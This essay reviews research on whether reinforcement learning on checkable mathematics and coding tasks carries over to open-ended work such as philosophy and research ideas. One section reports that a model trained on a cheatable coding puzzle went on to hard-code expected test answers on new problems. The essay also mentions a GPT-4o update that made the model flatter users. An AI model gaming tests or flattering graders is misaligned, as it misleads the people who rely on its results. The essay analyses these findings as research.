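If training a model on sums, programs and proofs also made it better at philosophy and at choosing research ideas, the shortage of rewards for that work would matter much less. AI companies are betting heavily that something like this will happen. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes the bet as training on millions of verifiable tasks in the hope of producing a general ability to make progress on open-ended ones.

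### What could carry over

Writing a proof and writing an essay about free will both require keeping track of assumptions and noticing when a step doesn't follow. If training on proofs strengthens those abilities, it should improve the essay too. Models' scores on tests in very different subjects tend to rise together, which may be a sign of shared abilities. But as Epoch AI notes in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), the scores may also rise together because companies work on each subject separately and release all the improvements at once.

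Training on a single subject gives a better test. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. Its average score rose from 30% to 51% on four tests of coding, science, planning and medicine, and from 46% to 53% on four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. When they trained the same base model to imitate a stronger model's solutions to mathematics problems, its average on the last four fell to 21%. However, all eight tests have right answers, so the study shows only that skill carries over from one checkable task to another.

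Habits might also carry over, so that a model that learns to plan, reread and revise in mathematics does the same with an essay. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) found that models trained mainly on mathematics did poorly at chat and creative writing. They scored 10 to 25 points below models that the researchers had trained to reason before answering ordinary requests, using a reward model to score the answers. The reasoning itself helped, as one Llama model averaged 44.0 on chat tests after this training and 35.8 after the same training without reasoning. So reasoning before answering helps with open-ended requests, but models seem to need practice doing it on such requests.

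Cheating can carry over too. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a model trained on a coding version of the Countdown puzzle in which it could cheat. On a different set of programming problems, it cheated 39.6% of the time, compared with 11.5% before training, although the rate varied a lot between training runs. It wrote the expected test answers into its programs, a trick it had not encountered in training. The researchers' method is meant to confine cheating to a set of extra weights, and removing those weights reduced the rate to 9.9%.

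*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* covers related work in which models trained on minor examples of reward hacking went on to exploit new rewards and, in some cases, to misbehave more broadly. A model that has learned to aim for whatever passes a test might also aim for whatever satisfies a philosopher's marking criteria. The programming experiment is a reason to check whether this happens with essays, though it doesn't show that it does.

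### Why the same training can help one task and harm another

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

Their explanation is that a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and that training changes which strategies it picks. In an idealised version of the theory, the model ends up using only the strategies that the training problems support most, in their original proportions. Let S be the set of those strategies, M the set that would work on a new task, and π₀ the model's probabilities before training. The chance of picking a strategy that works is then

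$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Suppose that, on philosophical questions, a model derives consequences 40% of the time, looks for a counterexample 30% of the time, checks whether the question is confused 20% of the time and draws an analogy 10% of the time. If training on mathematics favors the first two strategies equally and eliminates the others, their shares become 57% and 43%. The model's chance of choosing the right approach then rises from 30% to 43% on a question that needs a counterexample, but falls from 20% to zero on a question that is confused. In practice, training is unlikely to eliminate a strategy completely, but competition mathematics gives a model very little practice in responding that a question makes no sense.

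Cheng and colleagues also compared the approaches that the Qwen model took to 240 questions before and after training, using 16 answers per question. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that didn't appear among the original model's 16, but those approaches may have been rare before training rather than new.

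This narrowing could harm research, where one good idea in a thousand may be enough. On mathematics tests, the trained models usually solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, however, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

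Comparisons of RLVR with RLHF usually change the prompts and the source of the reward at the same time. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) changes them separately. Each of its main runs started from the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and used 5,000 prompts, the same training algorithm and 60 rounds of training.

The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier, which compared the final answer with the known one, or from a reward model, which scored responses without using the known answer. The table shows scores in mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2). AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model rates the tested model's answers above those of a fixed reference model, corrected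 for answer length.

| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics | Programming | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
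| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Mathematics and programming scores improved by similar amounts in every run. Training on chat requests raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did, even though nothing checked the answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness from human preferences. Training with the verifier still gave slightly better results on the hardest competition problems.

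The open-ended scores varied far more. With the reward model, they were 34.3 after training on mathematics prompts and 61.2 after training on chat prompts. With a verifier, they reached only 29.9 and 35.1. More checkable questions did not appear to help. General-Reasoner-4B, which another group trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3.

Most of the difference came from the prompts. On mathematics problems, replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points, and replacing those problems with chat requests then added another 26.9. On web questions, switching from the verifier to the reward model added more, 12.7 points, perhaps because a good answer to them contains more than a final number. This kind of verifier does not work on chat requests, because they have no known answers.

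Mathematics training raised the open-ended score from 4.3 to 29.9, but much of this gain may come from the model simply learning to give a complete and relevant answer. Nobody had trained the original model to act as an assistant, and a short training run on 1,000 chat prompts raised its score to 34.8.

Training on mathematics before chat didn't clearly improve chat performance either. A model trained this way scored 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2, while a model trained on chat alone scored 61.2. On Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended requests, the model trained on mathematics first scored slightly higher, 80.3 to 79.4.

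The main pattern also appeared in a model twice as large. When Yin and colleagues replaced their judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the AlpacaEval 2 gaps between the chat-trained model and the verifier-trained ones shrank by more than half, but the models' ranking stayed the same.

These tests measure which answers a judge prefers, not whether a model has discovered anything. A model could gain 27 points by writing clearer and more helpful replies without having better research ideas. Yin and colleagues also tested the models without extended reasoning, which mathematics training may improve most. Their results are good evidence about small chat models, but weaker evidence about the large reasoning models that people now use for research.

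A verifier can help with open-ended work if the training questions are about that work. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) describes turning open-ended data into multiple-choice questions, so that a program can check which option the model picked. On seven open-ended tests, two models trained this way scored an average of 2.6 and 3.3 points higher than with ordinary RLHF. A person or another model still has to decide which option is right.

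### Is open-ended work improving more slowly, or not at all?

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI not improving quickly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. He accepts that AI's research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but thinks they are probably still improving fast.

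His examples come from philosophy, law and writing. He expects models to match human experts on LMCA, the dataset of rated philosophical critiques, in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in a demanding legal benchmark, and by November GPT-6.2 could complete about 16%. In a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI-generated text to passages by famous authors more than half the time.

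This is strong evidence that models are improving at many things beyond mathematics and programming, but much weaker evidence that training on mathematics and programming is the cause. Legal work, for example, could have improved because AI companies pay lawyers to help train models, without any transfer from other subjects. Some of the examples are also easier than the work they represent. LMCA tests whether a model can grade a critique, not whether it can produce an important new one, and TasteVal normally gives the model a quick and accurate score. The newspaper quiz measures what people enjoy reading.

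"Hard to check" also covers tasks with little in common. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares the distinction between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks to "splitting birds into ravens and non-ravens". One reader of that post expects AI to automate tasks that are only expensive to check much sooner than other hard-to-check tasks. If so, fast progress in law or drug testing would be little evidence about philosophy, where spending more money doesn't make checks reliable.

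Patel argues that a task has to be "grindable" as well as reliably checkable, meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point. He thinks this is an underrated reason why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming, even though it is easy to tell whether an AI agent has ordered the right item from a website. A developer can give each of a thousand agents its own copy of a software project, but Amazon will block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can, with a lot of work, build copies of popular websites, but not of the market in which a new company has to survive.

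Philosophy has the opposite problem. A model can write a thousand essays on the same question without affecting anything outside the computer, but nobody can score them reliably. Patel's argument is therefore a better explanation of why it is hard to train models on laboratory science, where each attempt uses up materials and time.

Patel says that whether RLVR alone will generalise to such work is an open empirical question, but he has doubts. One comes from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models may get worse on texts longer than those they trained on. Patel thinks this hints that training on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. His caution seems right, because the remark was about the length of the text rather than the type of task.

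Patel expects the next advance to come from models that learn on the job. In one version, a user works with an AI for a week and then gives it a thumbs up or down. If it gets a thumbs up, its weights are updated with what it learned. This would give the model experience that no simulation contains. But it would also bring back the problem of rewarding models for approval, as in the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

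METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results of the research organisation's first Frontier Risk Report, which covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but they were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary. Todd and Patel would both expect such a gap, and a comparison made at one time can't show whether it is closing.

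Evidence about change over time is harder to find. *The length of horizons* discusses an earlier METR study in which agents did worse on messier tasks than the length of those tasks would predict, but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones. That supports Todd's view. However, the post objects that none of METR's tasks were very messy. On METR's 16-point messiness scale, writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, benchmarks in general have this gap because they have to run quickly and automatically, which leads their designers to choose mostly clean tasks with definite endings.

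### Telling real progress from better-looking answers

A test that only records success or failure can make slow progress look like no progress. Suppose a research task has ten steps that must all be right, and the chance of getting each step right rises from 50% to 70% to 90% over three generations of models. The chance of completing the whole task rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. With ten attempts per model, the first two generations would probably both score zero.

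*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes something similar with a real task, in which 12 models from a three-year period tried to reproduce a piece of research. The ability seemed to appear suddenly but had improved steadily, and a finer measure would have shown this years earlier. The first models' attempts were too far off for a check to grade. Researchers could look for the same kind of trend in philosophy by giving one question to models from several years and grading parts of each answer, such as whether it states the opposing view fairly. Flat scores on every part would be much better evidence of no progress than a series of failed essays.

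To show that checkable training caused an improvement, researchers would have to train one copy of a model with the checkable tasks and another without them, then compare the two on work that neither had practised. Epoch AI wants benchmarks that are far from anything in a model's training and that give the model no other reason to do badly. It has so far reported that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game and can rebuild software almost as well in rarely used programming languages as in popular ones. Both tasks have checkable answers, and Epoch AI considers it much less clear how far such gains extend to tasks whose answers cannot be checked.

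Training with only an answer key never rewards a model for pleasing a grader. If philosophers in a blind comparison preferred the essays a model wrote after such training to those it wrote before it, better reasoning would be a more likely explanation than if the model had been trained using a reward model based on people's preferences.

Researchers can test research ideas more strictly by carrying out ideas from both versions of the model, as Si and colleagues did with human and AI ideas. If the trained version's ideas got higher ratings but worked no better, the model would only have become better at impressing reviewers. Philosophers can't run such an experiment, but they could count faults that both sides of a dispute recognise, such as misquotations and invalid inferences. Fewer of those faults would mean the work had improved, even if philosophers still disagreed about every conclusion.
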